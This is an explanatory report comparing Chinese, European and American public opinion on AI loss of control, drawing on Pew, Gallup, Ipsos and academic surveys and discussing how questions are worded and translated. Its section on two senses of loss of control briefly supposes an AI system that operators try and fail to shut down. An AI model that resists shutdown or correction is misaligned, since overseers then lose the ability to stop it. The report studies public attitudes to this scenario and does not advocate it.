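# Public and government concern about loss of control over AI in China, Europe and the United States

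## What is being compared

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. It could happen suddenly, or gradually as people hand decisions over to machines. Many researchers consider it one way AI could become an existential threat, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Pollsters have begun to ask the public about it, and governments now discuss it in official documents.

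*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes the United States and China as central to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. European countries are also technologically advanced, but much of the AI they use comes from elsewhere, and their influence comes more from regulation. The questions are whether the three publics differ in how much they fear loss of control, whether their governments differ in the same way, and whether either difference matters for an agreement between states. Public opinion and government policy need separate evidence because a government may be more or less worried than its people.

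### A mood, a belief and a priority

In September 2026, two American polling organisations each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reported that people were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), published by Gallup, reported that optimism outweighed concern, although worry ran high in Western countries. Both findings can be true, because a person can feel hopeful about AI as a whole and still expect it to destroy jobs.

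Surveys of concern about AI measure at least three things that reports often conflate: a general mood, a belief that a particular harm is possible, and the priority a person gives to that harm. Pew measures the mood by asking Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. Because the question doesn't name a harm, people thinking of fake videos, a child's homework or a machine takeover may all give the same answer.

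Questions about belief measure whether people expect a specific harm. In the same June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 71% expected fewer, up from 64% in 2024. Since 52% were mainly concerned about AI, at least 19% of American adults expected job losses without being mainly concerned.

How concerned a country appears relative to others also depends on which harm or use of AI a survey asks about. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) uses data from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in many countries put the same questions to their own populations. Americans worried more than the average of 29 countries about AI taking over jobs (68% compared with about 60%), but they were close to the average in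 their unease about an operation performed by a robot.

Pollsters measure how much priority people give AI by asking them to name the most important problem facing their country, or to rank AI against prices, health care, crime and war. Someone may agree that AI could escape human control and still rank it tenth, and politicians can usually neglect a fear ranked that low without losing support. High agreement with a statement about AI risk is therefore weak evidence that people would change their vote, or give anything up, to reduce the risk.

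Believing that AI is dangerous does not determine what people want their government to do about it. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, and found that those who saw more risk in AI tended to support its military use more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own state to have it because adversaries will use it. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show cause, but if this explanation is right, fear of AI could encourage an arms race as well as restraint.

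### Two senses of loss of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often leave "control" undefined. Many of the definitions the paper collects concern AI systems that people cannot constrain. Human oversight fails, and an autonomous system keeps doing things that nobody wants. Loss of control is typically pictured as an event in which operators try to shut a system down and cannot.

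People could also lose control gradually, by handing decisions over to AI. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues on how economies, cultures and states could drift away from human preferences as AI spreads through them, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Each step may look sensible at the time. For example, a bank might let software decide on loans, or a ministry might let it sort benefit claims, and the staff who once did the work might leave. Each system may still have a working off switch, but turning it off could be too disruptive because nobody would be left to do the work.

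Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, it has long been possible for people to lose some control to AI far weaker than superintelligence. They also point out that writers often assume that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, without explaining how.

Survey questions tend to cover only one of the two senses. Jungherr and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives." This statement describes gradually handing decisions over to AI. Someone who thinks office software will always obey its owners, but dislikes how much the owners leave to it, can strongly agree. Researchers therefore can't use the answers to estimate how many people expect AI that nobody can switch off.

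A poll question about AI systems that can't be stopped would need different wording from one about people losing the ability to overrule software. Suppose a pollster asked how likely it is that people will one day try to shut down an advanced AI system and fail. Someone who worries about a welfare office that no longer employs anyone able to overrule its software could answer "very unlikely", and the pollster would then count that person as unworried about loss of control.

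Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. The question doesn't specify how, so a respondent might agree because of AI-designed weapons without ever thinking of machines that disobey. The difference matters for a treaty because a rule that developers must be able to shut their systems down would address the fear of unstoppable AI but do little about people gradually handing decisions over to AI.

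### Anquan

Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means preventing accidents and unintended harm, and "security" usually means protecting against attackers. *Anquan* covers both, and readers infer the meaning from context. Food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security are all kinds of *anquan*. The German word *Sicherheit* is equally broad.

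In Chinese policy, "safety" also covers political security, including the stability of Communist Party rule, and information security, including control over what people can publish and read online. A Chinese document with "AI safety" in its English title may deal with data leaks, fraud and forbidden content, either alongside AI that escapes human control or instead of it.

This makes such a document easy to misread. A Western reader who trusts the English title can conclude that Beijing fears loss of control when the text hardly mentions it. Another reader, seeing the provisions on content, may dismiss the whole document as censorship and overlook a serious passage on loss of control. The narrower Chinese word *shikong* (失控), "out of control", is a useful sign of this concern, whereas the number of times "safety" occurs in a translation is not. What the document requires companies or officials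 to do about loss of control is a better sign still.

Translation into Chinese loses information too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a change of emphasis, but a translator can render both names with the same Chinese words. Delegations from two states can accept a sentence about AI *anquan* while having different dangers in mind. Pollsters face the same problem, because a Chinese respondent who worries about "AI *anquan*" may be thinking of stolen personal data.

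### How to read the surveys

In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, so every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its American panel this way. It posts letters to a random sample of households from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. Most people who receive a letter never take part, and *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for Pew's American surveys. Pew compensates by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily.

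In later sections, "online panel" means a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet, usually for small rewards. The pollster fills quotas from this pool until the sample resembles the population in traits such as sex, age and region. Quotas cannot correct for traits they don't cover. If people who join panels like technology more than their neighbours of the same age and sex do, the survey will overstate how much the public likes technology. This weakness comes from how people are recruited, not from answering online. Pew recruited the 5,023 Americans in its June 2025 survey at random, and 4,842 of them answered online.

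The margin of error shows how far a result may be from the true figure only because the pollster surveyed a sample rather than everybody. For those 5,023 adults it was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, which means that about 95 in 100 such samples would give a result that close to the true figure. For the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 it was 1.8 points. Between the two surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 50% to 52%, a change small enough to be chance. The margin does not account for misleading questions or for people who refuse to answer. It has no firm basis for a quota sample, because nobody knows each person's chance of selection.

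Reports on many countries often give a median, the middle figure when the countries are ranked. Across the 25 countries surveyed by Poushter and colleagues, the median share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 34%. This was the figure for the Netherlands, which ranked thirteenth, while the figure was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Each country counts equally whatever its population, so India affects the median no more than Greece does.

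Academic surveys often measure agreement on a 7-point scale, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") with 4 as the midpoint, and report an average. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the British average for the statement about losing control over our lives was 5.34. This is clearly on the side of agreement, but it can't be compared directly with Pew's 52% because it is an average score, not a percentage.

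Small differences in wording can affect answers as much as the scale does. The British and French versions of the statement on existential threats contain "could", whereas the German version contains *wird* ("will"), which is harder to agree with. The British average on that statement was 5.60 and the German average was 5.03, a gap of 0.57. The gap was only 0.29 on the statement about losing control over our lives, whose British and German versions match closely. The difference in wording may therefore be part of the reason Germans appear less worried about existential threats.

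### Which publics pollsters measure well

The American public is the best measured of the three. Pew asks large random samples of Americans the same question year after year, so a change in its figures can show a change in opinion. For Europe, Poushter and colleagues used nationally representative telephone surveys in nine European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The International Social Survey Programme adds smaller countries such as Croatia, Lithuania and Slovenia. Europe does not have a single public to measure, since the share of people more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy.

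National averages also hide most of the disagreement. Bautista and colleagues analysed answers on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation. The rest was between people in the same country. None of the questions was about loss of control, and the data did not include mainland China, so the split could be different in either case. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about phrases like "what Americans think".

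International surveys cover mainland China poorly. The 25-country survey of 2025 included Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia and Australia, but not China. The many figures about China in that report show how far people elsewhere trust it to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists no mainland Chinese sample for its spring 2026 interviews, so the 37-country report from that September almost certainly leaves China out too. The International Social Survey Programme covers Taiwan but not the mainland.

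Most figures on Chinese opinion come from online panels. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Chinese respondents from a panel run by the polling company Ipsos, which adjusted its quotas slightly in China and Taiwan to finish on time. The sample represents adult internet users and leaves out Chinese people who are offline, many of them old or rural. Excluding them probably biases the results towards optimism, since Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI.

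Jungherr and colleagues recruited all nine samples in the same way, which makes their comparison fairer than one between a Chinese online panel and an American probability sample. Even so, leaving out people who are offline excludes a larger share of the population in China than in Britain or the United States. Preference falsification, in which people hide views that seem risky, may further distort Chinese answers.

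Even with better coverage, national averages can be compared safely only if the survey questions measure the same thing on the same scale everywhere, a property called measurement invariance. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho write that no standardised global data on AI opinion existed when Gallup prepared its 2026 World Poll of more than 140 countries. They warn that a question that is easy to understand in one country could confuse people in another.

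## Polls of general concern, excitement and trust in AI

Pew Research Center (2025) asked 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by telephone or face to face, whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, and added the answers of its American panel. The 25 countries covered include the United States and European countries, but not mainland China. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Feeling both equally was the most common answer in 15 of the countries, and excitement was the most common in none. Roughly half the adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited.

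The middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", is hard to interpret because people can choose it if they expect AI both to cure diseases and to wreck the labour market, or if they have barely thought about it. Pew's question therefore measures which way people lean but not how strongly they feel.

In 2026 Pew widened the survey to 37 countries. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 37% were mainly concerned about AI, up from 34% in the earlier survey, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. The rise may reflect the change in countries rather than growing concern. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Lippert reports growing concern only "in some places".

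Pew also asked people in all 37 countries how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In 34 of them, more people expected fewer jobs than expected more. TechSpot gives medians of 46% for fewer jobs, 13% for little difference and 9% for more jobs, with 25% unsure. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, ahead of the United States. Yet a year earlier South Korea had been the least worried of 25 countries, with only 16% mainly concerned about AI. South Korean opinion may have changed since then, but the 60-point gap suggests that many South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without being mainly concerned about it.

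### The American trend

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they feel concerned or excited about AI. The table gives the percentages from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The last three columns show the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
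|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 | 55 |

Almost all of the national increase was a 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults were the least concerned age group in 2021, but by 2026 they were as concerned as people over 65. The share of young adults who were mainly excited fell from 25% to 11% over the same five years.

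Pew also changed the wording of the question. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", after explaining that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. It later asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without an explanation. Pew treats the results as one trend, but the change in wording may account for part of the difference between 2021 and 2026.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys from 2026, all using probability samples, to find out how much wording matters. Only 9% of Americans chose the positive answer in Pew's survey, and the same share did so in a survey of 3,270 adults by Gallup and Bentley University. Both surveys offered a middle answer. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good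 and 55% chose harm. The positive share was nearly four times as large as in Pew's survey, but negative answers still outnumbered positive ones.

All five surveys found more negative than positive views. Strong feelings were mostly negative too. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Concern was common in both parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited in Pew's survey. Roser's comparison leaves little doubt that Americans view AI more negatively than positively. The percentages depend heavily on the question asked, so figures from different surveys in different countries shouldn't be compared directly.

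### Why Gallup found more optimism

Gallup's 37-country survey with Microsoft appears to contradict Pew's on how people feel about AI. In 34 of the countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about it, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

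The two organisations surveyed different sets of countries. Gallup's results include Egypt, Malta and the Palestinian territories, for example, but it has not yet reported on Germany or France. The difference in their questions probably matters more. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and concern is easy to admit. A person can like using AI and feel generally good about it, but still have enough worries to choose "more concerned than excited".

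The two surveys agree on the United States. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that the United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only countries in Gallup's survey where negative feelings outweighed positive ones. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because frequent AI users usually worry less about it, yet these countries have many daily users.

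Diego-Rosell suggests that people's reported feelings about AI may partly reflect how anxious they already are about their lives. Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from this existing anxiety. They also can't show whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people are more willing to use it. If using AI did reduce worry, concern in Western countries might fade as AI spreads. The American trend gives little support to this, since concern has risen fastest among young adults, most of whom use chatbots.

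### China in the international polls

Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans or Europeans in every international poll that gives comparable figures. Edelman, a public relations company that regularly polls people about trust, reported in November 2025 that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States.

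Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, draws on two larger surveys. In one, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. It asked whether they agreed with a series of statements, including that AI products and services made them excited and, separately, that they made them nervous, so people could agree with both. China and Indonesia had the highest shares of excited people, and fewer than half the respondents in either country were nervous, compared with 52% across all countries. People in North American and European countries were generally less excited and more nervous.

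Some people agree with almost any survey statement, and if this habit is more common in one country than another, it can create a false difference between them. This habit can't fully explain the Chinese results, because people who agreed with everything would have said they were nervous as well as excited, and most Chinese respondents did not say they were nervous.

Other answers in the Ipsos survey suggest what Chinese respondents had in mind. In China, 78% expected AI to help them get things done faster, compared with 56% across all countries. Chinese respondents were also more optimistic than most about their own jobs and the job market. More than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, though they would not necessarily welcome every change.

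Ipsos also asked whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. Opinion in Germany and France therefore improved at least as fast as in China, though from a much lower starting point. In contrast to the American trend, these results show that familiarity with AI products has not made every Western public more negative about them. Ipsos supplied its 2025 figures for China to Stanford and may not have published them in its own reports, which would make them harder to check.

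The second survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries and focused on work. More than 80% of respondents in China said they regularly used AI at work, and Stanford HAI describes trust there as similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees used AI regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it.

The Melbourne and KPMG researchers surveyed people online, so their sample may overstate how familiar Chinese people are with AI. The differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but those controls don't account for differences between city and countryside. A United Nations survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries found much lower use. Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) reports that about 23.6% of people in the group of countries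 that includes China had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month. That figure is an average for several countries and includes people without jobs, so the two surveys don't directly conflict.

Published figures for the share of Chinese respondents who see more benefit than harm in AI range from 69% to more than 85%, a clear majority in either case. Differences in question wording could explain the gap without any change in Chinese opinion. One pollster may ask whether people agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while another asks them to choose between benefit, harm and a neutral answer. People may also think of a translation app when asked about "products and services", and of unemployment or surveillance when asked about "society". In the American surveys that Roser compared, the positive share ranged from 9% to 34% in the same year.

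"Trust" means different things in these polls. Gallup asked whether people trusted AI to provide accurate information. The Melbourne researchers asked whether people relied on its output for decisions and felt comfortable sharing information with it. An American who distrusts chatbots because they invent facts would count as distrustful in Gallup's survey but might not fear losing control of AI, which is often a fear of systems that work extremely well. A Chinese user could trust an AI assistant's answers completely and still worry about what a far more capable system would do.

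### Differences within Europe

The 21-point gap between Germany and Italy in Pew's 2025 survey is as large as the gap between Germany and the United States. Differences within a single European country can be larger. In Greece, according to Poushter and colleagues, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 34. Among Greeks who were online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of other Greeks. In the United Kingdom the clearest divide was by gender, with 47% of women mainly concerned, compared with 32% of men.

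In *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, Dessewffy (2026) reports on a nine-country survey by the research project Mandate, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Dessewffy also finds that hostility to AI on the political left is mainly British and American.

Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know when asked about AI's merits. Dessewffy reads the survey as showing demand for rules rather than bans. With so many people undecided, European opinion could still change considerably, for example after a serious accident or a well-publicised success.

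Countries rank differently depending on the question asked. The polling company YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade. 33% of Poles and 30% of French respondents said they were "cautious". The French were the most likely to say they were "concerned", at 27%, close to the 26% of Americans and 25% of Britons. In Mandate's survey, by contrast, people on the continent were clearly less negative than Americans and Britons. France may differ from its neighbours, or French people may expect more harm in the future than they see now.

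Germany shows a similar mismatch. Relatively few Germans were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's survey, but only 39% trusted it in Edelman's. Someone could distrust AI without being very concerned about it if they find it unreliable and don't expect it to matter very much. The two results make Germany hard to place on a single scale from fearful to enthusiastic.

### Does national income explain concern?

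People in richer countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, found this in Pew's 2025 data. In the United Nations survey, people in the highest-income countries used AI more but may have trusted it less. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in poorer countries were much less likely to expect job losses. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more.

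One explanation is that AI threatens the kind of work most common in rich countries. Large language models can already do much of what clerks, programmers and junior lawyers do, but they pose less of a direct threat to farmers and market traders. People in rich countries also have more to lose from disruption and may see less need for rapid change.

Concern about AI tends to be higher in richer countries, but wealth doesn't reliably predict concern in any particular country. South Korea and Israel are rich, but South Korea had the lowest concern in 2025 and Israelis were more excited than concerned in 2026. Brazil is a middle-income country, yet about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned. The pattern partly reverses within Europe, where Italians and Greeks were more worried than Germans and the Dutch, who are richer.

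Part of the relationship may come from people who have no opinion. Suppose that in two countries half of those with a view about AI are mainly concerned. If everyone in the first country has a view but only 60% in the second do, a poll will show 50% concern in the first and 30% in the second. Something similar happens with the question about jobs. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the most common answer, and TechSpot notes that uncertainty among poorer and less educated people accounts for much of the gap between social groups in middle-income countries.

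Differences within countries also suggest that wealth itself does not make people worry about AI. In about half of the countries in the 2025 survey, people with less education, who usually earn less, were more likely to be mainly concerned. If wealth caused the worry, the better-off in each country should be the more worried. Other features of rich countries, such as the kinds of jobs people do, the news they read or their confidence in the future, may matter more.

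Economics Observatory suggests that language may also help explain concern about AI, since other English-speaking countries are almost as concerned as the United States. Gallup's list of worried countries includes Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland and New Zealand. These countries share much of their news and online debate with the United States, where many of the best-known warnings about AI originate. But language can be only part of the explanation, since the Netherlands is also on Gallup's list, and Italy and Greece are among the more worried countries in Pew's survey.

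China's low level of worry fits the general pattern for middle-income countries. But Brazil is also a middle-income country, and its public was among the most worried in Pew's survey. Income alone therefore cannot account for Chinese optimism, and explanations specific to China need evidence from inside the country.

### AI that "takes control"

The British research company Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. The countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, but not China. Just over a third of respondents placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to the news organisation GZERO Media (2026). AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI, followed by the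 French, the British and the Germans.

The survey covers loss of control more directly than most polls of general mood. Job losses, misuse by criminals and others, and loss of human control over advanced AI were among the most common fears. GZERO Media reports that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Pollsters can be more confident that they haven't suggested a danger when people raise it in their own words. However, "takes control" could refer to either sudden or gradual loss of control.

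Respondents also thought of China as a competitor. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in 11 of the 15 countries, a clear majority believed China was ahead of the United States in AI, although many of them did not trust it. That combination fits Jungherr and colleagues' explanation of why people who fear AI may still want their own state to have it.

Polls of general mood can also understate fear of the most extreme outcomes. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The combined 73% is 21 points higher than the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's survey three months earlier. The two samples were different, but the gap implies that many Americans worry about human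 survival while feeling at least as excited as concerned about AI in daily life. China's high trust and excitement could likewise coexist with widespread fear of losing control.

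## Surveys that ask directly about loss of control

Few researchers have asked people in several countries whether they fear losing control of AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental tasks, was almost absent from the empirical work. About one study in ten compared countries, while 28.3% of the studies focused on the United States and 8.4% on China.

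Jungherr and colleagues therefore offer a rare survey, which ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026 in six European countries, China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated four statements about the risks of AI from 1 to 7, or answered "cannot assess". One statement was about losing control over our lives and another was about existential threats. The other two said that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment and that it will help political parties to manipulate voters. Ipsos removed 1,388 people who rushed or gave suspiciously uniform answers, and another 241 who failed attention checks.

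The table shows the average answers, with the countries in order of their worry about losing control.

| Country | Losing control over our lives | Existential threats | Job losses | Manipulation of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.34 | 5.60 | 5.36 | 5.28 |
| France | 5.31 | 5.65 | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| United States | 5.27 | 5.59 | 5.23 | 5.16 |
| Spain | 5.19 | 5.40 | 5.34 | 5.24 |
| Italy | 5.12 | 4.85 | 5.10 | 4.91 |
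| Taiwan | 5.11 | 5.33 | 5.29 | 4.81 |
| Germany | 5.05 | 5.03 | 4.49 | 5.11 |
| Finland | 4.74 | 5.54 | 4.94 | 5.08 |
| China | 4.20 | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.55 |

Every average is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even in China the average respondent leaned towards agreeing with all four statements. China had the lowest scores on losing control and on voter manipulation. Italians were about as worried as the Chinese about existential threats, and Germans were less worried than the Chinese about jobs.

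### How large the gap is

A one-point gap between two countries' averages means more when people within each country give similar answers. Researchers therefore often divide the gap by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers typically vary within the two groups.

For the statement about losing control, 907 Americans gave an average of 5.27 with a standard deviation of 1.62, and 938 Chinese respondents gave an average of 4.20 with a standard deviation of 1.72. The calculation has three steps:

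- Gap: 5.27 − 4.20 = 1.07
- Pooled standard deviation: √[(906 × 1.62² + 937 × 1.72²) ÷ 1,843] ≈ 1.67
- Standardised gap: 1.07 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 0.64

The same steps give the following results for all four statements.

| Statement | Gap between the US and China | Pooled standard deviation | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control over our lives | 1.07 | 1.67 | 0.64 |
| Existential threats | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.44 |
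| Manipulation of voters | 0.61 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| Job losses | 0.56 | 1.63 | 0.34 |

The difference of 0.64 falls between what psychologists conventionally call medium (0.5) and large (0.8), and the two publics still overlap a great deal. If the answers in each country followed a bell curve, about a quarter of Chinese respondents would be more worried about losing control than the average American. This estimate is approximate because answers on a seven-point scale only roughly follow such a curve.

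Of the four statements, Chinese and American respondents differ most on losing control, where the gap is 1.07 points, compared with an average of 0.62 on the other three. Even if a general reluctance to agree with criticism of AI lowered all the Chinese answers by 0.62 points, it would leave 0.45 points of the gap on losing control unexplained.

China stands out more for its low overall level of worry than for the order in which its people rank these fears. Chinese people and Finns both agreed least with the statement about control, which scored 0.69 below existential threats in China and 0.80 below in Finland.

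The six European countries average 5.1 on losing control and 5.3 on existential threats, slightly below the American averages of 5.3 and 5.6. How Europeans compare with Americans depends heavily on the question. In Pew's 2025 survey, for example, Germans were far less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned about AI, but their standardised gap from Americans on losing control is only 0.13.

The same respondents also rated four statements about benefits, such as economic growth and better handling of crises. China was the only country where the average for benefits (5.24) exceeded the average for risks (4.56). Americans gave 4.55 for benefits and 5.30 for risks, and the French 4.25 and 5.43. People in Taiwan were nearly as hopeful as mainland Chinese, at 5.00, but their score for fear of losing control was 0.91 higher. People can evidently have high hopes for AI and still fear losing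 control of it, so optimism alone poorly explains the low Chinese score.

### Chance, translation and measurement

Chance can't account for the 1.07-point gap between China and the United States, which would have a margin of error of about 0.15 if Ipsos had drawn random samples. The Chinese average is only 0.20 above the midpoint, with a margin of about 0.11. A modest bias in the panel could turn that slight agreement into slight disagreement, but only a very large bias could close the gap with the United States.

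Translation affects some comparisons more than others. Jungherr and colleagues wrote the questionnaire in German. Ipsos translated it into English and then used the English version as the basis for the other translations. The English version softened the statement on existential threats from "will" to "could", and the later translations kept that change, so only the German version has the stronger wording. The statement on jobs changed in the same way. The German version says that AI will destroy many jobs and lead to high unemployment, while the English version says only that this is likely. This difference may partly explain why Germany scored lower than China on jobs.

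The Chinese version of the statement on existential threats uses a word for "may", so the translation problem in the German version doesn't explain China's low score. The two Chinese-language versions of the statement on control also differ, though less. The mainland text says we may lose control of our lives, while the Taiwanese text says we may face the *risk* of losing it, which is slightly easier to agree with. This wording may have widened the gap between Taiwan and the mainland, which is 0.91 on control but 0.44 on existential threats, where the two texts nearly match.

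All versions of the existential statement concern AI development that is "unchecked" or, in Chinese and several other languages, uncontrolled. A person who is sure that the government will keep AI development in check can therefore agree strongly without expecting a catastrophe. The Chinese score of 4.89 shows that respondents tend to see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, not that they expect AI to become uncontrolled.

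A more basic doubt is whether answers from different countries are comparable, which depends on measurement invariance. In the usual statistical model, a person's answer is a starting level, plus the strength of the attitude multiplied by a weight, plus noise. If the weights are the same in every country (metric invariance), researchers can compare relationships between attitudes, such as whether worried people in each country are also more willing to use military force. To compare national averages, they also need the starting levels to be the same (scalar invariance). If the starting levels differ, an American and a Chinese person with the same level of fear will tend to choose different numbers.

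Jungherr and colleagues tested their questions on military AI for invariance, meaning whether the questions work the same way in each country. They forced the countries to share the same values in the model and counted a drop of more than 0.010 in a standard index of fit as a failure. With equal weights, the index fell by 0.002 or less. With equal starting levels, it fell by 0.015 when they treated all six questions as one scale, which failed, and by 0.009 when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, which narrowly passed. They advise readers to treat the national averages as approximate.

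They report no such test for the four statements about risk. The answers to these statements are about as consistent with one another in China as elsewhere. On a common measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, China scores 0.73, Germany 0.74 and the United States 0.81. But consistency within a country doesn't show that the starting levels match between countries.

Differences in how people use the scale could explain the whole gap on control only if Chinese people who fear losing control as much as Americans do chose numbers more than a full point lower. Chinese respondents don't avoid high numbers in general, since their averages were higher than the American ones on the benefits of AI and on confidence in international rules. They might still avoid high numbers when the subject is risk, either from habit or from caution about criticising a technology that their government promotes. It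 seems safe to conclude that the Chinese panel expressed less fear of losing control than the American and European panels did, but the exact figure of 0.64 is much less certain.

The 0.64 gap between the Chinese and American publics also concerns the gradual handing over of decisions to AI. The gap could be smaller or larger for AI that nobody can switch off.

### Human control over weapons

Jungherr and colleagues designed these questions to study attitudes to military AI, and the answers about military uses show more directly what people want humans to control. One statement was that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. The table gives average agreement with this statement, then two measures of how appropriate people found military uses of AI, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

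| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Support for six military uses | Support for fully autonomous lethal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.61 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.83 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.79 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.88 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.97 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.00 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.15 | 4.87 |
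| China | 5.49 | 5.39 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.06 |

Agreement that humans must keep control of killing is high everywhere. The American and Chinese publics differ less on this principle, with a standardised gap of about 0.39, than on whether AI threatens people's control over their daily lives, where the gap is 0.64.

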